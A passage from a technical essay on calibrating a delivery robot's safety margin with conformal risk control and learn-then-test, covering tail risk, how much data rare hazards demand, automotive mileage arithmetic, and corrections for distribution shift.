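The average matters more to someone who sees many calibrations. If the company recalibrated every month on 999 fresh missions and conditions stayed the same, the realised risk averaged over the year would lie between about 0.8% and 1.2% in 95% of years. A regulator who looks at hundreds of separately calibrated fleets is in a similar position.

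Neither guarantee implies a useful version of the other. If the average realised risk is at most 1%, Markov's inequality implies only that at most 5% of calibration sets can lead to a risk of 20% or more. Using this inequality to guarantee a risk of at most 1% for 95% of calibration sets would require a conformal risk control target of 0.05%. With 999 missions, the correction term alone is 0.1%, which exceeds that target, so the robot would have to stay in its depot. Learn-then-test at δ = 5% allows a collision on every mission after the 5% of calibrations that mislead and a risk of 1% after the rest, so on its own it bounds the expected loss only at 5.95%.

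### How far the realised risk strays

If the loss is always 0 or 1 and never rises as the system becomes more cautious, the realised risk follows a beta distribution, as the coverage of split conformal prediction does. Each mission's score is again the smallest margin at which the robot avoids a collision. The 999 calibration scores divide the population of missions into 1,000 slices, from easiest to hardest. Each slice holds 0.1% of missions on average, but the actual sizes are random. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) uses an old result that gives the joint distribution of these sizes. If the scores are continuous, this distribution is the same for every population.

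At a target of 1%, conformal risk control allows nine collisions and sets the margin at the tenth-highest score. Only missions in the ten hardest slices still end in a collision, so the realised risk is the total size of those ten slices out of 1,000. This total follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, whose mean is exactly 1%. In general, if a procedure allows k collisions in n missions, its realised risk follows Beta(k + 1, n − k).

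| Calibration missions | Risk above 1% | Above 1.5% | Above 2% | Above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 37% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| 999 | 46% | 7% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 49% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The table gives the share of calibration sets for which conformal risk control at a 1% target leads to a realised risk above each level. With more data, the share above the target rises towards one half, because the distribution of realised risk becomes symmetrical around 1%, but the size of the excess shrinks. With 99 missions, one calibration set in 20 leads to a risk more than three times the target.

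These figures assume that the engineer can set the margin to any value. The robot has only six margins, so the procedure rounds up to the next one, and the realised risk can only be lower than the risk in the table.

Snell and Griffiths also measured how often conformal risk control exceeds its target. In a simulation with 10 calibration cases and a target of 40%, the average risk over 10,000 trials was 33.6%, below the target as the theorem guarantees, but the risk was above 40% in 20.92% of trials. They then tuned a model that lists the kinds of object in photographs, using 1,000 calibration images, and the share of missed objects exceeded the target in 43.76% of 10,000 random splits. Some of that variation comes from the test sets of 3,952 images, but the figure is close to what we would expect from the table.

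### What confidence costs

Learn-then-test, using the exact binomial test at δ = 5% and testing the margins from widest to narrowest, allows up to four collisions in 999 missions, so its realised risk follows Beta(5, 995).

| | Conformal risk control | Learn-then-test |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions tolerated in 999 missions | 9 | 4 |
| Average realised risk | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the risk is above 1% | 46% | 2.9% |
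| Chance that it is above 1.5% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Margin chosen in the example | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |

To provide this confidence, the robot runs, on average, only half the risk its owner was willing to accept. With a clearance of 0.4 m on each side, a robot 0.55 m wide needs a gap of at least 1.35 m, and with 0.6 m it needs 1.75 m. In gaps between these widths, the more cautious robot has to wait, find a way around or give up. As data accumulate, the robot can use more of the accepted risk. With 9,999 missions the test would tolerate 83 collisions, and the average realised risk would be 0.84%.

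For a collision indicator, conformal risk control differs from the earlier methods that control risk with high probability only in how many collisions it tolerates, although Angelopoulos and colleagues present it as technically quite different. With a target of 0.5%, conformal risk control would also have chosen a 0.6 m margin. An engineer who prefers the narrower margin can keep it and report that the expected risk is at most 1% and that 95% of calibration sets lead to a risk below about 1.6%.

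At a margin with k collisions, both procedures' results come from the distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k). Its mean is the corrected average that conformal risk control compares with α, and its probability of a risk above α is the exact binomial p-value that learn-then-test uses. At 0.5 m, with seven collisions, the mean is 0.8% and the probability of a risk above 1% is 0.22.

Snell and Griffiths extend this to losses of any size. They sort the calibration losses at a setting, put the ceiling B last, and multiply each by a random slice size. The sum is an upper bound on the risk, and repeating the draw many times gives a distribution for this bound. Its mean is again the corrected average. Rather than compare the mean with α, they choose the least cautious setting at which at least 95% of the draws are at or below α. On the photographs, this rule exceeded the target in 5.11% of splits and listed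 3.04 objects per image, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control. Risk-controlling prediction sets, an older high-probability method that they ran with Hoeffding's inequality, never exceeded the target but listed 3.57.

At a margin of 0.3 m, about 15% of the draws of the robot's severity-weighted loss would exceed the 0.2% target, so the rule would reject that margin, as learn-then-test did.

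Snell and Griffiths interpret the 95% as a statement about the particular system, given its own calibration data, and claim that it holds whatever the engineer believed beforehand. That seems too strong. If an engineer's last five robots all had collisions in 2% of missions, the engineer would have good reason to doubt that the sixth robot's collision rate is below 1% after seeing four collisions in 999 missions. For a collision indicator, the rule remains valid despite this objection, because it coincides with the exact binomial test and that test's proof applies to it.

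### Harm concentrated in one kind of mission

Like coverage, both guarantees average over all kinds of missions. Suppose one mission in 20 takes place at night in the rain, and 15% of those end in a collision, compared with 0.26% of the rest. The overall risk is just under 1%, but about three-quarters of the collisions happen on rainy nights. Learn-then-test would not prevent this, because it tests the same overall average, though with more confidence.

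Shahid (2026), in *When Calibration Fails the Vulnerable Hospital*, found this pattern in software that outlines brain tumours, using data from 1,251 patients at 20 hospitals. Calibrating one threshold on the pooled data protected the average hospital, but 40% of the hospitals missed more tumour than the target allowed, the worst by 7.8 percentage points. Calibrating each hospital separately would leave an average of about 63 patients for each, and the correction term alone would then be about 1.6 percentage points.

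The robot's engineer would face the same shortage. About 50 of the 999 missions would be on rainy nights, and with 50 cases the correction is 2%, so a separate 1% target for those missions would keep the robot in its depot on every rainy night. The engineer could fix this more easily with a simulator, by generating as many rainy nights as the budget allows. Learn-then-test can then treat each kind of mission as a separate hazard, as it did with collisions and blocked exits.

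*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) sorted photographs of everyday scenes into eight groups by how uncertain the model was and chose a separate threshold for each group. The model listed 3.86 objects per image on average, against 3.39 with a single threshold, and none of 1,000 trials exceeded the target. Grouping by the model's confidence instead gave shorter lists, averaging 3.44 objects, but 1.4% of trials exceeded the target.

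Such a guarantee covers only the groups that the engineer named. If the robot performs worst around children on scooters, a separate target for rainy nights will not reveal that.

### How bad the worst missions are

One fatal crash and 46 injury crashes add up to the same loss on the severity scale. An engineer can tell them apart with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases. CVaR at level β averages over the worst 1 − β fraction of missions, so CVaR at 99% covers the worst 1%.

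| Measure | Robot with 46 injury crashes per 1,000 missions | Robot with one fatal crash per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| CVaR at 95% (worst 50 missions) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| CVaR at 99% (worst 10 missions) | 0.022 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at 99.9% (worst mission) | 0.022 | 1 |

At the 95% level, CVaR cannot distinguish the two robots. All their harm falls within the worst 50 missions, so CVaR is the average loss multiplied by 20. At any level, if harm is rarer than the tail, CVaR is a fixed multiple of the average loss, and a CVaR target adds nothing to a target for the average. This is also true of a loss that is always 0 or 1, unless harm is common. A limit on CVaR is useful for graded losses, at a level where the tail is about as rare as the outcome the engineer fears.

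*Conformal Risk Training*, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, adapts conformal risk control to CVaR and answers, for that measure, a question that Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open. It uses the formula

CVaR_β(L) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − β).

Because CVaR is the minimum, any value of t gives an upper bound on it. The method works as follows:

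1. Fix t on data outside the calibration set.
2. Replace each calibration loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − β), and do the same to the ceiling B.
3. Run conformal risk control on the new losses with the CVaR target as α.

The new loss still never increases as the system becomes more cautious, so the original proof applies. The same argument covers the optimized certainty-equivalent risks, a larger family that includes the plain average. These risks replace max(L − t, 0)/(1 − β) with another function that penalises large losses.

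The new ceiling makes it hard to support a low CVaR target when harm is rare. With B = 1 and β = 99%, the ceiling is 100 when t = 0, so the correction for 999 missions is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Even if all 999 missions were harmless, they would support no CVaR target below 0.1, which is the CVaR of a robot that kills someone once in 1,000 missions.

The paper tested tail control on a battery that buys and sells electricity. The operator predicts prices for the next 24 hours and plans when to charge, and the setting scales the whole plan between 0 and full size. The loss is the money lost that day. The measured tail loss averaged at or below its target across ten random seeds, targets of 2, 5 and 10, and CVaR levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. Retraining the price model with the calibration step built in raised average profit by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibrating it afterwards. Both methods used a fresh calibration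 set.

At a target of 10, a score that combines profit with battery wear and spare capacity fell from 35.6 to 9.0 when the tail-risk measure moved from the worst 10% of days to the worst 1%. The ceiling on losses is weaker than the theorem requires, since the paper set it from the largest losses in the training and validation data. A price spike beyond anything in those data could break the guarantee, and tail control is supposed to guard against such spikes.

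This guarantee, too, holds only on average over calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Training* credits an earlier paper with a high-probability bound for a family of measures that includes CVaR. Such a bound is closer to what a single fleet needs.

The method of Esfeh and colleagues also aims to cover the setting actually chosen. It controls spectral risks, which are weighted averages of all the losses in which a worse loss never gets less weight than a milder one. The plain average weights all losses equally, and CVaR gives weight only to the tail. One of their mixtures puts 95% of the weight on the plain average and 5% on CVaR at 90%. Like Snell and Griffiths, they draw random slice sizes, and they accept a setting if a binomial test on 5,000 draws shows that at least 95% of draws are within the target.

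The supplement to *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* reports how much this enlarges the prediction sets of an image classifier with 1,000 classes. With a 5% target and 1,000 calibration images, the sets averaged 14.8 classes per image under conformal risk control. Under the new method, they averaged 17.6 when it controlled the plain average loss and 31.0 with the mixture. For another classifier, the new method's sets averaged 101 classes when it controlled CVaR at 90%, against 4.8 for split conformal prediction. Since a missed class counts as a loss of 1 whatever the image, this CVaR target amounted to a much stricter target for the average loss.

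At a 1% target, the method returned all 1,000 classes even with 5,000 calibration images and no extra weight on the tail. The candidate thresholds may have been too coarsely spaced. Too little data does not explain the result, because an exact binomial test on 5,000 images would accept a threshold with more than 30 misses.

Its main theorem states that the chosen setting meets the target with a probability that covers only the computer's random draws. This leaves out the uncertainty from the calibration set, which can by luck make a bad setting look good however many draws the computer makes. When the loss is 0 or 1 and the measure is the plain average, the acceptance rule again matches the exact binomial test, and the 5% can serve as the failure allowance. For other measures, the evidence is the paper's experiments.

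*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* applies tail measures to a moving vehicle. In simulation, the vehicle had to avoid an oncoming obstacle, and its forecasts of the obstacle's position were wrong by 0.5 m in each direction. The method calibrated a buffer around the obstacle on 1,000 recorded paths, using CVaR at 90% as the tail measure. A planner that used the biased forecasts without calibration avoided the obstacle in 67.5% of 1,000 runs, and the calibrated planner avoided it in all of them.

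The average tail risk stayed within its target at every forecast step. However, the planner broke its risk limit on 6.0% of the individual obstacle paths, though without a collision. This is possible because the guarantee covers only the average over all possible paths. The proof also assumes that the engineer knows the distribution of the loss, which the experiments estimated from 100 separate cases.

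### Choosing a guarantee

If one calibration will govern many episodes, the safety case should rest on a high-probability bound, such as the one from learn-then-test. Conformal risk control is enough if the system is recalibrated on fresh data often enough for lucky and unlucky calibrations to average out, or if the extra caution does more harm than an occasional excess that the engineer has quantified. In both cases, any situation or level of severity where nobody would accept worse results in exchange for better ones elsewhere needs its own target. A tail measure is worth adding only if the loss is graded and the calibration set is large enough to contain several examples of the cases that make up the tail.

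## How much data a rare hazard demands

A target of 1% is convenient for a worked example, but a regulator might accept collisions that injure people in only one in 10,000 missions, or one in a million. The proofs behind conformal risk control and learn-then-test hold for any target, but a lower target requires more calibration missions before either procedure can return anything other than the fallback.

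### The smallest calibration set that can work

The best an engineer can hope for is a calibration set without any harm. The corrected average in conformal risk control then consists only of the term for the next mission, B/(n + 1), which is at most α if

n ≥ B/α − 1.

With a collision indicator and a target of 1%, the minimum is 99 missions, as it was for split conformal prediction.

A better proof could not lower this minimum. Suppose a pool contains n harmless missions and one in which the robot collides at every margin. An engineer calibrates on n missions picked at random from the pool, and the robot then faces the remaining one. With probability 1/(n + 1), that is the mission with the collision. The calibration record is then clean, so any procedure that lets the robot drive after a clean record results in a collision. The expected loss of such a procedure is at least B/(n + 1), which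 is above α whenever n is below the minimum.

Learn-then-test needs a clean record that an unsafe setting would rarely produce. A setting with a true risk of α gets through n missions without a collision with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most δ if

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − α).

For small targets this is close to −ln(δ)/α, or 3/α at 95% confidence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive the same rule for automated cars in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* and note that the 3 becomes 9.2 at 99.99% confidence. The formula also works for graded losses between 0 and 1, because the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value equals (1 − α)ⁿ when every loss is zero.

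Each collision in the calibration set raises the minimum number of missions for conformal risk control by 1/α. For learn-then-test at 95% confidence, the first collision raises the minimum from 3/α to about 4.7/α.

| Target level | Conformal risk control, no collision | Conformal risk control, one collision | Learn-then-test, no collision | Learn-then-test, one collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 199 | 299 | 473 |
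| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 19,999 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 1,999,999 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

One robot driving 20-minute missions nonstop would need 38 years to complete a million. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each driving 20 missions a day, would need 50 days for a million missions or 150 days for three million. These times are for a single margin.

The choice of statistical method can further increase the number of missions needed. If the engineer divides δ among six margins with the Bonferroni correction, the 3 in 3/α becomes 4.8, whereas fixed-sequence testing leaves it unchanged. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compares several upper bounds on the risk. With the simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, the number of harmless missions needed grows with 1/α², so a target of 10⁻⁴ takes about 150 million.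 An empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, takes about 86,000.

Betting on the outcomes doesn't lower the minimum number of missions either. At a 1% target, the largest allowed stake reaches a wealth of 20 after the same 299 harmless missions, but a single collision at that stake reduces the wealth to zero permanently. With a more careful stake of 0.6, the engineer needs 501 harmless missions.

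A robot that meets the target can also fail a test with the minimum number of missions. A robot with a true risk of half the target has only a 22% chance of completing 3/α missions without a collision, and one with a tenth of the target risk has a 74% chance. With 4.7/α missions and one collision allowed, these chances rise to 31% and 92%. The engineer has to choose between the two plans before calibration.

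### Valid results that are no use

With 999 missions and a target of 10⁻⁴, conformal risk control keeps the robot in its depot even if it never collides with anything, because the correction term alone is ten times the target. The guarantee still holds, since a robot that stays in its depot does no harm. A safety case that reported only an expected collision rate of at most 0.01% could therefore be correct even if the robot never delivered a parcel, so it should also report the share of missions the robot accepts.

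A similar shortage arises when the target applies only to the cases on which a system acts. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) describes a system that sends some inputs to a simple model instead of an expensive one. If the simple model has no unacceptable results on 300 calibration cases, its rate of such results is at most 0.76% with 90% confidence. If the system would send it only 30 of those cases, the bound rises to 7.4%. If no threshold for choosing inputs qualifies, the system sends everything to the expensive model. These bounds are correct for one threshold fixed in advance. The paper's algorithm instead tries thresholds in turn until one passes, but the fixed-sequence proof it cites requires stopping at the first failure.

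For a severity-weighted loss, the minimum amount of data depends on the ratio of the loss ceiling to the target. Suppose a scratched bumper counts as 1 and a death as 1,000, and the target is an average loss of 0.1. That target allows a scratch on one mission in ten or a death on one in 10,000. Conformal risk control needs 1,000/0.1 − 1 = 9,999 harmless missions to support it, because a shorter record cannot rule out a higher death rate. In a medical example, Bates and colleagues give a missed stroke a loss of 100 and a missed normal scan a loss of 0.1. A target of 0.1 on that scale would need 999 scans.

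Capping the robot's loss at 100 would reduce the number of missions needed from 9,999 to 999, but a death would then count no more than an injury rated at 100. Without the cap, applying the target of 0.1 to the worst 1% of missions, using the method in *Conformal Risk Training*, would require 999,999 missions.

### How the car industry counts miles

Engineers of road vehicles use almost the same arithmetic with distance in place of missions. ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle has no fault but its design cannot handle a situation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through its example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason:

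1. Divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. This gives the distance human drivers cover between such collisions.
2. Turn this distance into an accepted rate A of unintended braking per kilometre, with a safety factor if desired.
3. Drive −ln(δ)/A kilometres. The system passes if it never brakes unintentionally.

If the system brakes unintentionally, the manufacturer may have to modify it and start a new test. The benchmark is conservative in one respect, because most unintended braking does not cause a collision.

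The standard sets no minimum confidence level, and according to Betschinske and colleagues its example uses 67%. The required distance is then about 1.1/A. Raising the confidence to 95% makes the drive 2.7 times as long, and raising it to 99% makes it about 4.2 times as long. (The paper gives 4.6 for 99%, which corresponds to a starting level of 63%.) The example therefore requires about as much data as conformal risk control, which needs at least 1/α harmless cases, enough for about 63% confidence that the risk is below α.

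The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The death rate on American roads is roughly one per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its developer would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death (RAND, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2016). One death during those miles would raise the figure to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles, so test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

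Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost driven that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About 50 million of them came in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so the current fleet could cover RAND's distance in about 17 months. These miles do not amount to RAND's demonstration, because the calculation assumes one system in unchanging conditions, while Waymo's software and cities changed over the years. Clubic also notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The miles also came after release, so they could not have justified it. Waymo describes the figures as retrospective validation and bases its judgement of readiness on its safety case.

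Less severe harm is much easier to measure. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied 50 million Waymo miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. But researchers first had to decide what to count. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the institute judged only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads, involving several companies' cars, serious enough for someone to have reported them to the police.

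Calibrating on outcomes makes each case cheaper to label. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of proving directly that a car's vision system causes few enough deaths, using Germany's 2019 road deaths as a benchmark. Under their most favourable assumptions, people would have to label 1.5 trillion images at a cost of €1.16 trillion, about a third of the country's economic output that year. An engineer who calibrates on collisions needs to know only whether each drive ended in one. But the distance required is still impractical, because showing that a car is ten times safer than a human driver would take about 7.5 billion kilometres without a death.

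### Starting from a prior belief

Developers usually know something about a vehicle before they road test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how much test driving a prior belief can replace. An assessor supplies only two judgements. The first is the probability θ, before any road test, that the vehicle meets an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than a human driver's. The second is the lowest rate any vehicle could achieve. Many prior distributions fit these judgements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

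If no deaths occur, the worst distribution has probability θ exactly at the goal and 1 − θ just above the rate p that the developer wants to rule out. For 95% confidence, the number of miles is then

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε).

For a rate equal to that of human drivers, a prior probability of 90% reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, and a prior probability of 10% raises the figure to 476 million. With a prior probability of 95%, the formula gives zero miles, because the developer already had the confidence that the test was meant to provide.

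One death raises the required mileage more under this method than under the usual one. To claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, a developer would need 1.15 billion miles if every rate were equally plausible beforehand, and 3.88 billion under the conservative method with θ = 90%. No amount of driving can support a claim of a rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates.

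Zhao and colleagues also consider software updates. A developer that has driven the old version 69 million miles without a death, and is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, needs about 19 million more miles. If the developer is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million more.

The saving can make a test easy when the target is less demanding. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If there is 90% confidence before testing that the vehicles meet a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, supporting a claim of one in 1,000 takes fewer than 1,000 miles, compared with about 3,000 by the usual method. A delivery robot's target is closer to theirs than to a car's.

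All of this depends on the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a simple safety monitor without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted way to turn expert opinion into a prior and recommend treating all rates as equally plausible, which leads back to the 3/α rule. Learn-then-test needs no prior, so an engineer who uses one to shorten a test has to defend it in the safety case as a separate claim.

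### Calibrating only on hazardous episodes

Most missions contain no hazard, so most of a large calibration set provides little information. The engineer can split the risk into two parts:

R(λ) = e · q(λ) + (1 − e) · r(λ).

Let the exposure e be the share of missions in which a particular hazardous situation arises, q the average loss in those missions, and r the average loss in all others. Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked van in one mission in 1,000. If the engineer calibrates only on such missions, with a target of 1%, conformal risk control needs 99 of them without a collision. If r is zero, the expected loss per mission is then at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same bound by calibrating on ordinary missions would take 99,999 of them. Some developers of warning systems already calibrate on unsafe episodes alone.

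The savings depend on where the 99 episodes come from. A robot that collects them by driving needs about 99,000 missions, almost as many as before, so the engineer saves only on reruns, since just the 99 hazardous missions need repeating at the other margins. The method saves much more if the exposure and the episodes both come from sources that take less effort than new missions. How often people step out from behind vans depends mostly on the street, so logs from earlier robots or recordings from human couriers might supply the exposure, and a test track might supply the episodes.

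The exposure then needs its own bound. Suppose old logs contain 20 such encounters in 20,000 missions. The estimated exposure is one in 1,000, but with 97.5% confidence it is at most 1.54 in 1,000. To claim at most 10⁻⁵ collisions per mission with 95% confidence overall, the engineer must then show, also with 97.5% confidence, that at most 0.65% of these encounters end in a collision. This takes 568 encounters without a collision. Testing the claim directly would take about 300,000 ordinary missions without one. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same calculation in ISO 21448, which adds up the error allowances of the separate estimates.

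The exposure can also depend on the system's setting. Betschinske and colleagues cite the objection that an automated vehicle influences the situations it encounters. A delivery robot with a wide margin may move from a narrow pavement onto the carriageway more often and meet more cyclists there. The engineer therefore needs either the exposure for each margin or the highest exposure across the margins.

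The assumption that r is zero is harder to defend. If the remaining missions have a collision risk of only one in 10,000, the total risk is eleven times the claimed 10⁻⁵. Showing directly that r is below 10⁻⁵ would take about as many missions as the engineer was trying to avoid. Gottschalk and colleagues refuse to discount apparently harmless images because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have happened in situations that a person would not consider critical.

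A broader definition of the hazard makes r smaller. The engineer could define the hazardous missions as all those in which a person comes within the robot's reach, since the robot cannot hit anyone who never does. In a city, this happens on nearly every mission, so the saving disappears. Betschinske and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about choosing demanding test routes. The exception they accept without reservation is leaving out conditions in which the system is guaranteed to be inactive.

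With several hazards, the engineer must also divide the target among them. If ten situations each have an exposure of one in 1,000 and share a total target of 10⁻⁵ equally, the collision rate in each can be at most one in 1,000. That takes 999 harmless episodes in each situation, or 9,990 in all.

Redundancy also relies on multiplying probabilities. If two detectors fail independently, each in one case out of 1,000, both fail in one case out of a million. The engineer could then test each detector on about 3,700 cases instead of testing the pair on three million. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers with different data, designs and starting points, and found that the errors of even the most diverse pairs had a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, two detectors that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together about 600 times in a million. The experiments used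 small academic image sets, so the figure may not carry over to a robot, but they show that an engineer has to measure independence instead of assuming it.

### Staging and simulating the hazard

Testing six margins on a track, with the 299 encounters each that learn-then-test needs for a 1% target, would take 1,794 runs, or about 450 hours at 15 minutes each. This is feasible, but the staged encounters must resemble a random sample of real ones, so the engineer would have to draw speeds, distances and hiding places from recordings of real streets.

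Betschinske and colleagues describe a way to extend this to many hazards: list the scenarios in which the vehicle will operate, estimate how often each occurs per hour of driving, simulate the vehicle's response, and add up the expected harm. They found no agreed threshold for when such a list is complete. The method also assumes that behaviour varies smoothly between tested values, which research shows is not always true. A robot may stop for a pedestrian at 1.3 m/s and at 1.5 m/s but hit one at 1.4 m/s. They concluded that no alternative they reviewed could fully replace driving on real roads.

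With simulation, the number of missions is hardly a constraint. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and simulated more than 10 billion. But the real risk equals the simulated risk plus any risk the simulator leaves out. A million simulated missions without a collision support a claim of 10⁻⁶ risk in the simulation. To extend that claim to real roads, the engineer would have to show that the simulator leaves out less than 10⁻⁶ of risk, and checking this directly takes about three million real missions.

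The check becomes feasible when it is limited to a rare situation. If one mission in 1,000 contains the hidden pedestrian and the target is 10⁻⁵, the simulated collision rate for those encounters can be off by up to 1%. About 300 staged encounters without a collision can show that the real rate is below 1%, but those tests would then certify the margin without the simulator. The simulator is still useful for finding failures during development and for choosing which margins to test on the track.

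### Importance sampling

Estimating a small probability by ordinary sampling takes more data than bounding it. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, gives the relative error of a single ordinary sample as √((1 − p)/p) for an event with probability p, which is about 1,000 when p is one in a million. By its formula, an estimate within 50% of that probability with 95% confidence would take about 80 million samples.

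Importance sampling draws missions from an artificial distribution in which hazards are common, and corrects for this with weights. A mission's weight is its probability in service divided by its probability in the artificial distribution. Suppose the hidden pedestrian appears in half of the simulated missions but in only one in 1,000 missions in service. A mission with the pedestrian then has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and one without has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The average weighted loss over the artificial distribution equals the average loss in service.

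Conformal risk control can use the weighted loss directly, because that loss still never increases as the system becomes more cautious, and the proof applies to missions drawn from the artificial distribution. The only change is that the ceiling becomes the largest weighted loss a mission could have. If collisions can happen only in missions with the pedestrian, the ceiling is 0.002, and a target of 10⁻⁵ requires 0.002/10⁻⁵ − 1 = 199 missions, about half of which contain the pedestrian. This matches the result of calibrating on 99 hazardous episodes.

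If a collision is also possible in the other missions, the ceiling is 1.998, so the engineer needs about 199,800 missions, twice as many as with ordinary sampling. Importance sampling therefore saves data only if the engineer can show that the missions with large weights are harmless. This is again the assumption that r is zero.

The weights also have to be right. If people step out from behind vans twice as often as the engineer believes, the true risk from those missions can be twice the bound. The weights are simple for a single hazard, but a real route varies in geometry, weather, traffic and much else, and the engineer would need the joint probability of all of these. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that used importance sampling to justify a shorter distance.

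Prinster and colleagues combine importance weights with conformal risk control in a case where the weights are much easier to obtain. They cap how much more likely a new policy may make an action than a trusted policy does. A developer has both policies as software and can compute the ratio of the two probabilities for any action, apart from a normalising constant that the method estimates by sampling. The weights account for the change of policy after calibration. The same approach could work for rare hazards in a simulator, whose designer also knows the probability of every scenario, but the weights would be correct only for the designer's model of the street.

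*Safe Start* also mentions multilevel splitting, in which a simulator copies the missions that come closest to a collision and continues each copy with fresh randomness. This can break a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of about one in ten. The copies share a history, so the engineer can't count them as separate calibration missions, and the binomial test doesn't apply to them.

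### Near misses and extreme values

Counting near misses as harm does not reduce the data an engineer needs. Near misses are more common than collisions, so bounding them at the same target is harder. The engineer could instead multiply the rate of near misses by the share that end in a collision, but establishing that share can take as many missions as testing for collisions directly. If 1% of missions include a near miss and one near miss in 1,000 is a collision, the collision rate is 10⁻⁵. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is at most one in 1,000 takes 2,995 near misses without a collision, which the robot would need about 300,000 missions to produce.

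Engineers therefore have to estimate the share from other data. In an example that Betschinske and colleagues discuss, an emergency braking system often predicts a collision wrongly but rarely brakes as a result. Engineers can count the wrong predictions on the road, then run the current software on recordings from earlier vehicles to estimate what share of them lead to braking. This assumes that the new vehicle's sensors would lead to the same kinds of wrong predictions, and the paper lists how to check this as an open problem.

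Extreme value theory extrapolates from near misses to collisions that have not yet happened. The engineer records how close the robot came to a person in each mission, fits a curve to the closest approaches, and extends it to a distance of zero. The counts below are invented.

| Closest approach to a person | Missions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5 m | 100 |
| Under 0.4 m | 32 |
| Under 0.3 m | 10 |
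| Under 0.2 m | 3 |
| Under 0.1 m | 1 |

Each step of 0.1 m divides the count by about three. Continuing the pattern gives 0.3 collisions in 10,000 missions, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Without extrapolation, seeing no collisions in those missions supports only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, and lowering that bound to 3 × 10⁻⁵ would take about ten times as many collision-free missions. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and co-authors applied the theory to recordings of ordinary driving and obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from far less distance than a conventional test would need. The results depended heavily on which measure of closeness they used.

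The extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. Suppose that in one mission in 10,000 the detector fails to see a person and the robot drives into them. The true collision rate is then more than four times the extrapolated one. A sample of 10,000 missions has a 37% chance of containing no such failure, and the engineer's curve, fitted to people the robot saw and avoided, would not reveal this risk.

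Conformal risk control and learn-then-test both work from observed losses, so neither can use the extrapolated rate directly. The engineer can still fit the curves on development missions to decide which margin to test first. If the extrapolation suggests that 0.6 m is the narrowest margin that will meet the target, the engineer can run the large calibration set at that margin alone. This takes a sixth of the runs and does not affect the guarantee.

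## Keeping the bound when deployment differs from calibration

Both procedures assume that missions in service come from the same distribution as the calibration missions. That assumption rarely holds for long. Conditions change in winter, the robot goes to new places when it is set to operate less cautiously, and the developer keeps adjusting it. Researchers have ways to correct the bound for several of these changes, but each replaces the assumption with something else the developer must know.

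### Weighting old missions when the world changes

Suppose the engineer calibrates in summer, and 5% of winter missions cross icy pavements, which no summer mission crossed. If the robot collides on every icy mission, a margin certified for a 1% risk can have a true risk of almost 6% in winter.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, adapt the procedure to such changes. The engineer gives each calibration mission i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, without looking at the outcomes. If N is the sum of the weights, the procedure picks the smallest λ that satisfies

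(w_1·L_1(λ) + … + w_n·L_n(λ) + B)/(N + 1) ≤ α.

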